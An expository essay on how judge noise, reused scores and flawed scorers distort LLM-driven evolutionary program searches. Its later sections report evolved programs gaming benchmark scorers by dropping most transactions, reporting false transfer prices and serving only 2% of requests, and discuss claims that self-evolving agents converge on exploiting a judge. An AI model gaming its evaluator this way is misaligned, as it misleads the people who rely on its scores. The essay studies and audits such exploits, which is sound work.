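The noise in these models is drawn anew each generation, and survivors pass on only their true fitness. The models therefore do not cover a judge with a lasting bias. In them, strict selection slows progress but does not reverse it.

Fresh noise can reverse progress if most edits do damage. In the model from Schertzer and Wences (2023), *Relative vs absolute fitness in a population genetics model*, a parent has many more children far below its fitness than above it. The model's noise can represent an experimenter who cannot assess fitness clearly. When the noise exceeds a threshold, the formula gives a negative speed of evolution, so the population's fitness falls each generation. Reducing the noise helps a lot in that range but very little once selection is fairly accurate.

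The breeder's equation allows for this if an average edit lowers quality by δ:

$$\Delta q = i\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s} - \delta$$

In the scheduler example with fresh noise and a single parent, selection adds 0.076 percentage points to real recovery per generation. If the average edit lowers it by 0.1 points, real recovery falls, even though the simulator's scores are correct on average for every program. The children's average score also falls, so the team should notice the problem, unless the archive keeps an old score that was high by luck.

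### More candidates or more accurate scores

In practice, the noise in selection depends on the scoring budget. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested selectors on 100 reusable skills drawn from records of agents working on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Under realistic budgets, selection by running the skills picked the better of two only 49.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The parent-selection rules of two existing systems, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, did so 48.6% of the time with two runs per skill. An ideal selector that knew the true quality kept improving as it got more skills to choose from, so good candidates were available, and generating more would not have helped the real selectors.

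A team in this position can run each candidate several times. The table below shows the schedulers' real gain over ten generations, in percentage points of recovery, for different ways of dividing the 100 simulator runs in each generation, with one parent kept.

| Children × runs each | All error fresh | All error inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.93 | 1.69 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
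| 10 × 10 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

When the judge's error varies randomly each time it scores a candidate, testing ten children repeatedly is better than testing a hundred once. Repeated scoring doesn't reduce error that children inherit, so it only leaves fewer evaluations for other candidates. Scoring a few candidates repeatedly at the start therefore helps in deciding how to use the remaining evaluations, because it shows how much the scores vary.

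Repeats are less useful in a search that keeps many parents and combines them. The standard analysis comes from genetic algorithms, where Miller and Goldberg published a model in 1995 of how noise delays convergence. Sastry and Goldberg use an approximate form of it:

$$t = \frac{\pi}{2I}\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_f^2}}$$

Here t is the number of generations until the population converges, I is the selection intensity and m is the number of separate parts in a solution. σ_N² is the variance of the noise and σ_f² is the variance of true fitness. The last factor agrees with the breeder's equation, in which fresh noise divides the gain in quality by the same factor if no error is inherited.

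The population must also grow by the same factor, so that good parts do not disappear by chance early on. The total number of scorings therefore grows in proportion to 1 + σ_N²/σ_f². If noise and fitness have equal variance, the search needs about 41% more generations and a 41% larger population, which doubles the number of scorings.

Sastry and Goldberg compared such a population with a search that improves one solution part by part. The single-solution search was faster without noise, but with noise it had to score every variant many times, and the population was faster by a factor that grows roughly like m/ln m for parts of fixed size. A population tests each part in many different solutions, which cancels much of the noise without scoring any solution twice, an effect they call implicit averaging. Their result assumes that the parts contribute separately to fitness and that both searches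 are given the boundaries between parts, which is rarely true of programs.

The same formulas show when repeated scoring pays. Let producing a candidate cost a, let each scoring cost c, and score every candidate r times. Averaging divides the noise variance by r, so the total cost is proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma_N^2}{r\,\sigma_f^2}\right)(a + r c)$$

which is smallest at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_N}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{a}{c}}$$

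If candidates take almost no compute to make, the best r is one, and the compute budget should go into a larger population. If a language model's edit takes as much compute as 16 simulator runs and the two variances are equal, the best r is four runs per candidate. Repeats are more useful when candidates take a lot of compute to produce or when the archive keeps only a few parents.

### Do populations converge on a judge's flaw?

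*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) surveys the risks of agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or code. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue that variants which exploit a flaw in the judge survive in the greatest numbers, until the population reaches "a near-perfect game-theoretic exploitation of that flaw". They call the process exponential. They also say that a misaligned objective accumulates the error over generations instead of just sampling it.

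The second statement matches the breeder's equation, in which inherited error accumulates, unlike fresh noise. The first can also be right, but only under several conditions.

An exploit spreads only if offspring inherit it and the judge scores it higher than rivals' honest work. Suppose a candidate with score s becomes a parent with probability proportional to exp(βs), and an exploit scores Δ higher than everything else. Each generation then multiplies the odds that a candidate carries the exploit by exp(βΔ), so the odds grow exponentially, as the survey claims. An exploit that starts in one candidate in 1,000 spreads to more than half the population in 7 generations if βΔ = 1, and in about 69 if βΔ = 0.1.

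But an exploit can also die out. If later edits remove it from a fraction u of its carriers' children, its growth factor is (1 − u)exp(βΔ). With βΔ = 0.1, an exploit that one edit in ten destroys does not spread. Heavy fresh noise makes β small, which slows the spread of both exploits and real improvements.

Essays that exploit the judge can take over the population without later generations getting steadily better at exploiting it. Steady improvement requires new variation in inherited error in every generation. A judge that rewards length without limit allows this because essays can keep getting longer, but the five-point bonus for long essays stops adding variation once every essay earns it.

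Even when inherited error keeps growing, true quality falls only if changes that raise the judge's score tend to lower true quality. As in a single round of best-of-n, the covariance of quality and error must be below −σ_q², which is possible only if inherited error varies more than quality does. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, inherited error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6. With no fresh noise and the best of 100 candidates as the only parent, each generation raises the score by 4.0 and lowers true quality by 0.3.

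*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models a search in which an agent produces n variants in each round and an evaluator keeps the one closest to a target. The paper proves that if the target is wrong, the search still converges on it, at the same rate as it would on a correct one. Producing more variants per round speeds up this convergence, but the agent's shortfall from the true optimum still approaches a positive value that further search can't remove.

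The harm from a judge's wrong target depends on where that target lies relative to the starting point and the true optimum. For example, a search might start at 0 on a line and move to the judge's target at 10. If the true optimum is at 9, the search starts 9 away from it and ends 1 away. If the true optimum is at 3, the search starts 3 away and ends 7 away, so the team would have done better to keep the starting program. The judge's score improves in the same way in both cases.

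According to the theorem, the population can also recover if many such agents compete and the ones that really perform better leave more descendants, even though no evaluator ever detects its own error. Lin and colleagues' claim therefore also assumes that nothing outside the judge affects which agents survive. A team breaks that assumption if it tests its best programs in real use every few generations and removes those that fail.

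The survey gives little evidence that populations behave as it describes. For the convergence claim, it cites another survey, on reward hacking, and two 2022 papers, one by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt and one by Skalse and colleagues. Neither paper follows an evolving population. The survey's own experiments tested planted attacks, and all 40 persisted in Hermes, an open-source agent framework that modifies itself. This is good evidence that such a system retains harmful content, but persistence is only one of the conditions. Variants did not compete under a flawed judge, so the experiments could not measure whether selection makes a flaw spread or grow.

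## Archives that reuse old scores and a fixed test set

In the population models above, a lucky score helps a candidate for only one generation, because every child's score has new noise. Many program archives instead score a program once, store the score and compare every later program with it, so a lucky score lasts as long as the program stays in the archive.

### A best score that can only rise

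Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, describe an archive that holds a single program. In each round, a language model with fixed weights writes N edits of that program (64 or 512 in the main experiments), and the judge runs each edit once. The best edit replaces the stored program if it scores at least as high. The stored score r* therefore follows

$$r^*_{t+1} = \max\big(r^*_t,\; r_{t,1},\dots,r_{t,N}\big)$$

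The search never runs the stored program again, even if a second run could give a different score.

Suppose the judge adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and no edit changes true quality. After 1,000 scorings, the stored score is the highest of 1,000 draws and exceeds the program's true quality by 3.24 on average. The k-th program scored sets a new record with probability 1/k, so the first 1,000 produce an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 records. A chart of the best score therefore appears to show progress even though quality hasn't changed.

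Now the model writes a program that is truly better by 1. To beat a stored score of 3.24, the program needs noise of at least 2.24, which happens about 1.3% of the time. The model would have to write about 80 such programs before one entered the archive. That program's stored score would also be above 3.24, so the next improvement would have to beat an even higher score.

Unlike in a single round of best-of-n, the luck also keeps out better programs, and the model goes on editing a worse one.

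Scoring a program twice doesn't help if the archive keeps the higher score. Beck and colleagues also tried a version that stores several programs and keeps the highest reward seen for each distinct one. With two scores per program and noise of standard deviation 1, the higher score is 0.56 too high on average, while the mean of the two is correct on average.

### Lucky programs and lucky scores

The update rule did not cause this damage in Beck and colleagues' experiments, because all their tasks have executable verifiers. One task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. A candidate program returns the centres and radii, and a verifier checks them.

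Many such programs use random numbers, so a program may find a better packing in one run than in the next. A packing from a lucky run is still valid, and anyone can recheck it. Since the searcher wants the packing, the score contains no error apart from rounding and the effects of any loopholes in the verifier. For a team that wanted a program that packs circles reliably, the part of the score due to luck would be judge error.

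After 14 rounds of 512 edits, Hill Sampling reached a total radius of 2.635983085, just above the previous best published result of 2.635983077. On a problem posed by Erdős about the overlap between a function and its complement, where lower is better, it reached 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On a third problem, about sums and differences of integers, it did no better than repeated edits of the original program.

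On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tested larger archives that added more top programs, random older ones or ones chosen to be different. None did significantly better than storing a single program. The main comparisons used only three runs per method, so they could easily have missed small differences.

When scores are exact, an archive is useful because it keeps lucky programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs and, for each one, gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The typical new attempt reached 76% of the original score. The archive had therefore kept programs better than the model usually writes from those prompts, and later edits could build on them.

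### What re-scoring costs

The simplest remedy is to score every candidate several times and store the average. The table below applies this to the earlier example, with 1,000 scorings, equally good candidates and noise of standard deviation 1. The last two columns are for new candidates whose true quality is higher by 1 and which are scored as many times as the others.

| Scorings per candidate | Candidates scored | Error in the best stored score | Chance that a better newcomer gets in | Scorings per successful newcomer |
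|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3% | 80 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.41 | 21% | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 74% | 13 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.43 | 99.8% | 25 |

Scoring each newcomer ten times is the best of these choices, even though testing it then takes ten times as much work. The best number of scorings depends on how much better the newcomers are. If they were better by 3 instead of 1, about 40% of them would enter the archive after a single scoring, and repeats would mostly waste time.

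A team can save scorings by repeating them only for candidates that might replace a program in the archive. Suppose the team has an accurate average score for the archive's best program. It scores each newcomer once, and if that score is above the average, it scores the newcomer nine more times and decides using only those nine. A newcomer that is better by 1 gets in 84% of the time. One that is worse by 1 triggers the extra runs only 16% of the time, so it needs 2.4 scorings on average instead of 10.

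The average must exclude the newcomer's first score, because the newcomer got its extra runs by scoring high. The new averages still contain some luck, and programs with lucky averages are more likely to be kept, so stored scores still rise, but more slowly. Occasionally re-scoring the programs already in the archive can stop this.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics have tested these ideas on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides its archive into cells by how candidates behave and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. For a walking robot, the cells might stand for different ways of using its legs. OpenEvolve's archive works similarly. In these archives, noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell, where it may keep out candidates that belong there.

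*MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) compared a fixed number of scorings per candidate with an adaptive scheme that gives extra scorings to candidates competing for a cell. The Deep-Grid method in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) instead keeps many candidates in each cell, and a new candidate entering a full cell replaces one of them at random. A high score makes a candidate more likely to become a parent but doesn't protect it from replacement, so candidates with lucky scores eventually disappear without re-scoring. On three noisy tasks, including a simulated six-legged robot, Deep-Grid handled noise in behaviour better than earlier approaches and needed fewer evaluations.

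*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), also by Flageat and Cully, compares such methods, giving each the same number of evaluations per generation. One of its new methods re-scores the whole archive in every generation. With 500 programs in the archive and 100 new ones per generation, it does 600 scorings instead of 100. The paper justifies the extra scoring on the grounds that some hardware can run many simulations in parallel. Plain MAP-Elites again did poorly under noise, while Deep-Grid and the new sampling methods did well.

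### Scaffolds chosen on 30 questions

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found agentic scaffolds that had won their searches by luck. A scaffold is a program that arranges several language-model calls to answer a question. Majority voting, one of the simplest scaffolds, sends a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

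Gideoni and colleagues compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a single round of best-of-50. The searches ran each scaffold three times on all 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the winners were tested on the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three searches but by only about 5% for majority voting, which involved no search. The 2025 questions were probably harder, so the 5% is a rough estimate of the drop that selection did not cause.

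Re-running the winners ten times on the 2024 questions also gave lower accuracies than the searches had recorded. The questions were the same, so the difference came from random variation in the language model's answers. After this correction, the researchers found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and best-of-50.

The size of the effect is about what chance would produce. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that, for a majority vote among five answers, it takes about 60 runs of the question set to reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 percentage points. With three runs, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is.

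Running each scaffold 60 times instead of three would cost 20 times as much, so an ADAS search that can already cost $300 would cost about $6,000. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a cascade, which scores every scaffold on a small set and re-scores only the promising ones on a larger set. For example, a team could run 50 scaffolds three times each, then run the top five ten more times and choose the winner using only the new scores. This takes 200 runs instead of 150, and if the scaffolds are equally good, it reduces the winner's expected error from 5 points to about 1.4.

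With a cascade, best-of-n found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions, though it only matched a majority vote among ten answers. A cascade cannot recover a good scaffold whose first score was too low, so the first stage should let through more than a handful of scaffolds.

For final results, the paper recommends at least 300 question evaluations, or ten runs of 30 questions. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the model's answers, but ten runs of the same 30 questions carry less information than one run of 300 different ones, because a scaffold that happens to suit those 30 will suit them in every run.

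### One test set over many rounds

A program may score well because it happens to fit particular test items, as a scheduler may fit one fixed set of historical days, and its descendants can inherit this error. How large the error can get depends on how many candidates the search scores and whether earlier scores influenced later candidates.

Take a test set of m items, drawn at random from all the cases that matter, on which each candidate gets an average score between 0 and 1. For a candidate written without any knowledge of the items, the chance that its score is off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. If the team fixes all k candidates in advance, the chance that any of their scores is off by more than t is at most k times as large. The largest likely error therefore grows like

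$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{m}}$$

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 items and 1,000 candidates, this is about 0.03. A million candidates would raise it only to about 0.04.

This argument fails once scores influence which candidates come next. If the model writes a program after seeing which earlier ones did well, that program depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the study of this problem, called adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. In the worst case, the error can grow like √(k/m), which is about 0.3 for the same numbers.

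*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses old scores on a fixed test set. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so no program can truly do better than 50%. The searcher submits 1,000 programs that guess at random, and the best scores about 51.6%. The searcher then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and submits one more program, which answers each question by a majority vote among the 1,000.

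On these 10,000 questions, each voter is now right about 50.4% of the time. A vote among 1,000 of them combines these small advantages, and the final program scores

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi m}}\right) \approx 60\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new questions it would still score 50%. The error is 0.10 and not 0.3 because the worst-case formula leaves out the constants.

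A language model that edits one program at a time is unlikely to do anything like this, and the error in an ordinary archive can be much smaller. Suppose the model sees only the parent's code, with no scores or test results. Imagine fixing the model's random choices in advance for each of the k candidates. A program that is d edits away from the starting program is then fully determined by its line of ancestors, and there are at most about k^d possible lines. The simple argument works for this longer list of possible programs, and the error grows like

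$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln k}{m}}$$

For ten generations of 100 programs, d is 10 and the result is about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for a fixed list and 0.3 in the worst case. This result holds for any method of choosing parents from the archive. Prompts that include scores, other stored programs or failed test cases give the model more information about the test, so the error can be larger.

With 100 test items instead of 10,000, all these figures are ten times as large. A fixed list of 1,000 candidates then has a likely error of about 0.26, and the bound for ten generations is 0.8, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

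### Revealing less of the test

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if an entry beats the team's previous best by at least a set step η, and otherwise repeats the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a team can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many entries it submits, which limits how much the team can learn about the test items. With the best choice of step, the error of the leading score grows roughly like (ln(k)/m)^(1/3), or about 0.09 in the example.

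An archive can use the same idea by requiring a minimum improvement before a newcomer replaces the best program, but this makes a lucky stored score even harder to remove. In the earlier example with noise of standard deviation 1, a required margin of 0.5 would cut the better newcomer's chance of replacing the stored program from 1.3% to 0.3%. The margin makes sense only if the archive also re-scores its best program.

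Dwork and colleagues protect the test set by adding a little random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to build a program out of many tiny differences between scores. With the right amount of noise, the worst-case error grows roughly as k^(1/4)/√m, or about 0.06 for 1,000 candidates, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

If tests are easy to generate, a search can use new ones in every generation. Fitting one generation's tests then gives a program's children no advantage, and the scoring error is independent in each generation. But the archive's old scores come from different tests, so the search has to re-score the stored programs before comparing them with new ones.

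### Contest programs on private tests

Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset records 121 runs by four evolutionary systems. In the private re-scoring, they compared the starting program with the one that ended with the best public score, for 30 combinations of a run and an AtCoder contest problem. They found that the private result improved in 9 cases, worsened in 9 and did not change in 12.

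Their main finding is that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their counts of 3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 put three systems above that threshold. With so few problems per system, a single result can move a system across it.

Five of the nine drops were smaller than 50 rating points and may mean little. The other four were 69, 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Three of those four came from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which also achieved all the large private gains. On one problem, three of the four systems lost private rating points, and Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicts overfitting better than the choice of system.

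Private test scores don't show whether a program had a lucky run or fitted the public cases. Re-running the winners on the public tests, as Gideoni and colleagues did with their scaffolds, would show which happened. Fitting is plausible because the most common edits in EvoTrace changed numerical settings, such as how quickly a search routine inside the program narrows its choices. A setting can suit the public cases without improving the method.

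The timing of the best scores doesn't show whether they came from luck or real improvement either. On the contest problems, the typical run reached its best public score after 49% of its budget. If all programs in a run were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be equally likely to come at any point, so the typical figure would be 50%. But a few real improvements followed by a stall could also produce 49%. On the mathematical tasks, the typical figure was 75%.

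### Held-out accuracy in short searches

Better evidence comes from searches that keep the final test set out of the search. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 short searches for better prompts and small Python functions. Each task had a search set of 16 to 36 items and a held-out set of 12 to 72 items for the final score. They compared editing the best prompt or function so far with editing the original every time, which amounts to best-of-n.

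Across seven tasks, building on the best candidate raised accuracy on new, held-out items from 67.1% to 90.9%. In most versions, the model that wrote the edits saw up to four search items with their correct answers, which gave it far more information about the search set than a score would. The loop also stored the best candidate's score without checking it again and stopped as soon as a candidate scored 100%.

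The table compares search-set accuracy after seven edits with final held-out accuracy, averaged over the five tasks where the original had the most room for improvement.

| What each edit started from | What the model saw | Search set | Held-out set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First four failures | 58.7% | 50.6% | 8.1 |
| Original | Four varied failures | 65.0% | 59.2% | 5.8 |
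| Original | Summary of all failures | 76.7% | 72.3% | 4.4 |
| Best so far | First four failures | 97.1% | 94.3% | 2.8 |
| Best so far | Four varied failures | 98.3% | 93.3% | 5.0 |
| Best so far | Summary of all failures | 95.6% | 92.1% | 3.5 |

The gaps are no larger for searches that built on earlier winners. (Two of the five tasks allowed up to 11 edits, so their final gaps may differ slightly.) This is partly because a score near 100% has little room to be too high. The searches also ran only 8 or 12 evaluations, including the original, so selection and reuse of the search set had little opportunity to widen the gaps. An archive that uses the same 24 items for 1,000 evaluations could behave very differently.

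Most of these tasks also suit an archive particularly well. Yang and Shi left rules or label names out of the original prompt, and the search had to discover them from its failures. The search and held-out sets covered the same categories, so a rule learned from one worked on the other. On two tasks based on public benchmarks, building on the best candidate raised held-out accuracy by only 8.8 points on average.

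Copying information from the search set into the prompt helped on one of those two tasks and hurt on the other. In a follow-up, the researchers told the model to add to the prompt every task-specific fact it learned from its failures. Held-out accuracy rose from 37.2% to 85.6% on sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names the original prompt did not give. It fell from 65.3% to 59.2% on spotting errors in translations, where the original prompt already listed all the possible answers. The details copied for the translation task seem to have been specific to the 18 search items.

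## A scheduling exploit found by running more searches

Yang and Shi's searches ran for at most 12 evaluations each. Two studies from IBM Research ran much longer searches, repeated each one 40 times and also tried independent sampling on the same tasks. In September, Oved, Pony and colleagues asked in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) how to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. In October, the same researchers counted the tokens those searches used and checked the winning programs. They argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) that most of evolution's lead over sampling then disappears.

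Both studies used GPT-5 mini and three search strategies. OpenEvolve keeps an archive of 40 programs divided among islands. AdaEvolve gives more of the budget to directions that have recently improved the score, and EvoX changes its rule for choosing parents during the search. Each iteration produces one candidate program, or proposal. Each strategy ran 40 seeds of 200 iterations on each of five tasks, producing 8,000 proposals per task. As a baseline, GPT-5 mini wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

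Two of the tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, are mathematical. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks are ordering database transactions, finding cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and assigning language models to GPUs (PRISM). These three come from ADRS-Bench, a collection of computer-systems problems.

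Cheng, Liu and colleagues argued in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), and again two months later in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), that systems problems suit automated search because their solutions are easy to verify. One example in the first paper was checking that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Such a check is easy to write, but the benchmark's scorer for transaction scheduling didn't include one.

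### Three transactions out of 300

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that must succeed or fail together. When two transactions need the same data, one may have to wait for the other, so the order in which the database runs a batch affects the total time it takes, called the makespan. The best human-designed method, which the ADRS Team's *Automating Algorithm Discovery* describes, builds the order one transaction at a time. At each step, it randomly samples a few of the remaining transactions and adds the one that lengthens the makespan least.

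The benchmark converts makespan to a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1+\text{makespan}}$$

The human-designed method scores 2,725, which corresponds to a makespan of 366. Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve three times with GPT-5, and it averaged 4,239. EvoX's best program from 40 seeds scored 4,386, with a makespan of 227. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, about five times the sampling baseline's score, with a makespan of 46.

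AdaEvolve's program got this score by scheduling only one transaction from each of the scorer's three workloads, which contain 100 transactions each. The validity check only tests whether the returned list is a permutation of the transactions it contains, so a list with a single transaction passes.

OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw on a smaller scale. It completed two of the workloads, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third, and scored 4,973. Because the makespan is in the denominator, each further cut of the same size raises the score more than the last. Reducing it from 227 to 200 adds about 600 points, and reducing it from 200 to 46 adds another 16,300. A score of 21,277 looks suspicious, but 4,973 is only 13% above the score for EvoX's complete schedules and could easily be mistaken for real progress.

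The scorer draws a random workload for each evaluation, so scores are noisy, and Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from every seed. This removed lucky draws from the final scores, but it didn't expose either program, because a program that drops transactions does so on any workload.

### How many seeds it takes

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found the full exploit. If a team had run only k of those seeds, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the two would be

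$$1-\frac{(40-k)(39-k)}{40\cdot 39}$$

which is 5% for one seed, 15% for three, 44% for ten and 76% for twenty. According to Oved and colleagues, researchers usually run one seed and sometimes up to three, so most would never have seen the exploit.

The expected score of a single AdaEvolve seed was 4,766. If both exploits scored about 21,277, the other 38 seeds averaged about 3,900. The table below assumes that the best program without an exploit from ten or twenty seeds scores about 4,300, close to AdaEvolve's best after the researchers removed the exploits. The last column counts exploits as zero.

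| Seeds | Chance of an exploit | Winner's expected score | Expected score with exploits counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4,800 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 44% | 11,800 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 76% | 17,100 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 100% | 21,300 | 0 |

This is overoptimization from running more searches, even though no individual search ran any longer.

The percentages describe subsets of these 40 runs. If each new run has a 5% chance of finding the exploit, the rare-exploit formula for best-of-n gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten runs finds it, and a 64% chance for twenty. The 5% is uncertain, since two cases in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%. The rate also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedulers they checked placed every transaction.

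### How selection spread the exploit

In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit. Like the teacher's bonus for long essays, the exploit could not grow further, because a program that schedules one transaction per workload has almost no transactions left to drop.

Independent sampling did not find the exploit. The reported ratios imply that the best of the 8,000 samples scored about 4,200. The absence of the exploit from these samples is weak evidence that building on earlier winners makes exploits easier to discover. Across the three strategies, 3 of 120 seeds ended with a program that dropped transactions, two from AdaEvolve and one from OpenEvolve. That is about one discovery per 8,000 proposals. If independent samples found exploits at the same rate, a pool of 8,000 would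 contain none 37% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that the archive multiplied the exploit after the search found it.

To remove the exploits, Oved and colleagues re-ran programs and counted the transactions in each schedule. They went through each seed's candidates in order and re-ran one only if its score would beat the best that had already passed. This took about six re-runs per seed instead of 200. At equal token budgets, AdaEvolve's score relative to sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

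An audit after the search can't recover the iterations already used to edit exploits. The researchers had to exclude three seeds because all their top programs were exploits. If the scorer had counted transactions from the start, those seeds could have kept improving real schedulers. Storing one coverage number per candidate during the search would also have made the re-runs unnecessary.

### A broadcast plan with false prices

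In Cloudcast, a program plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others, and cheaper plans score higher. The program returns its routes together with data about the network links they use. The simulator takes prices from this data instead of from the original network, so a program that returns lower prices gets a lower bill.

Running such a program again doesn't reveal the problem, because the simulator computes the same false bill every time and the entire error carries over. The program also passes a coverage check, since it delivers all the data. Oved and colleagues caught the problem by comparing the returned links with the original network. EvoX's best program on this task had false prices, and removing it reduced EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%.

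The researchers found flaws in the scorers for all three systems tasks. The third column below counts the seeds whose best program used the flaw, out of the seeds they could check.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Affected seeds | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
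| Cloudcast | False transfer prices | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because a filter removed them first |
| Circle packing, Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each | None |

The PRISM flaw was by far the most common. Under all three strategies, a team that kept the highest-scoring program would have chosen a nearly useless one. The flaw was also the easiest to catch, because the logs already recorded the share of requests each program served.

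### Weaknesses in programs that do the whole job

A scheduler can complete every transaction and still be worse than its score suggests. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 evolved programs on five systems tasks, including the same three. Its tool searches for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the original human-written one. It found 49 distinct weaknesses. The evolved program took much longer to run in 25 of them, used much more memory in 11, crashed or returned an invalid result in 7, and gave a worse solution in 6.

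One of the crashes came from a program that balances load across a language model's specialised parts, or experts, by copying the busiest ones. The original program assigned one copy at a time and recalculated the load after each. The evolved version assigned up to 20 copies at a time from a list of the busiest experts. On a workload with only 8 experts, it ran past the end of the list and crashed.

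Zhou and colleagues then put their tool inside an AdaEvolve search with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave a penalty of −100 to any candidate with a weakness. The gain over the human-designed method fell from 49% to 3.9% on transaction scheduling and from 19% to zero on PRISM, but the final score on load balancing rose from 0.141 to 0.153. A prompt that only warned the model about weaknesses did not prevent them.

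The drop from 49% to 3.9% doesn't mean the rest of the gain was false. Many of the weaknesses in transaction scheduling were in the scheduler's own use of time and memory, which the benchmark's makespan score leaves out. A team that plans large batches in advance might accept a slow scheduler that finds better orders, but for a busy database that must decide within milliseconds, the same program could be worse than the one it replaced.

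### Equal budgets in tokens

An independent sample uses about 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, because its prompt contains only the task description. A proposal uses 16,000 to 39,000, because its prompt also contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. On average, a proposal uses about six times as many tokens as a sample, so a comparison with equal numbers of candidates gives evolution a much larger token budget.

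It can also favour one evolutionary strategy over another. AdaEvolve averages 33,900 tokens per proposal and OpenEvolve 23,000, and on the Heilbronn problem the gap reaches a factor of 1.9. Counting model calls instead helps little, because the number of tokens per call also varies by more than a factor of two.

For each token budget, Oved and colleagues divided the tokens equally among k seeds and calculated the average best score over all possible choices of k seeds from the 40. They then used the k that gave the highest average. Sampling got as many draws as the same tokens would buy. (Tokens leave out the cost of running the judge, so there is a case for other ways to match the two searches.)

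The table gives evolution's score divided by sampling's score, as a range over the three strategies. All the figures come from after the audit.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Equal numbers of candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
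| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution led sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of strategy and task, and trailed slightly on one. On the other three, all of them Heilbronn, it led by 23% to 28%. The researchers' explanation is that a good program can be improved repeatedly on Heilbronn, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit.

Comparing by tokens instead of candidates reduced evolution's average lead only from about 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% with equal numbers of candidates. That is a smaller effect than they suggest when they say that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of accounting. Sampling's best score grows so slowly with n that six times as many draws add little. On transaction scheduling, nearly all the correction came from removing the exploits.

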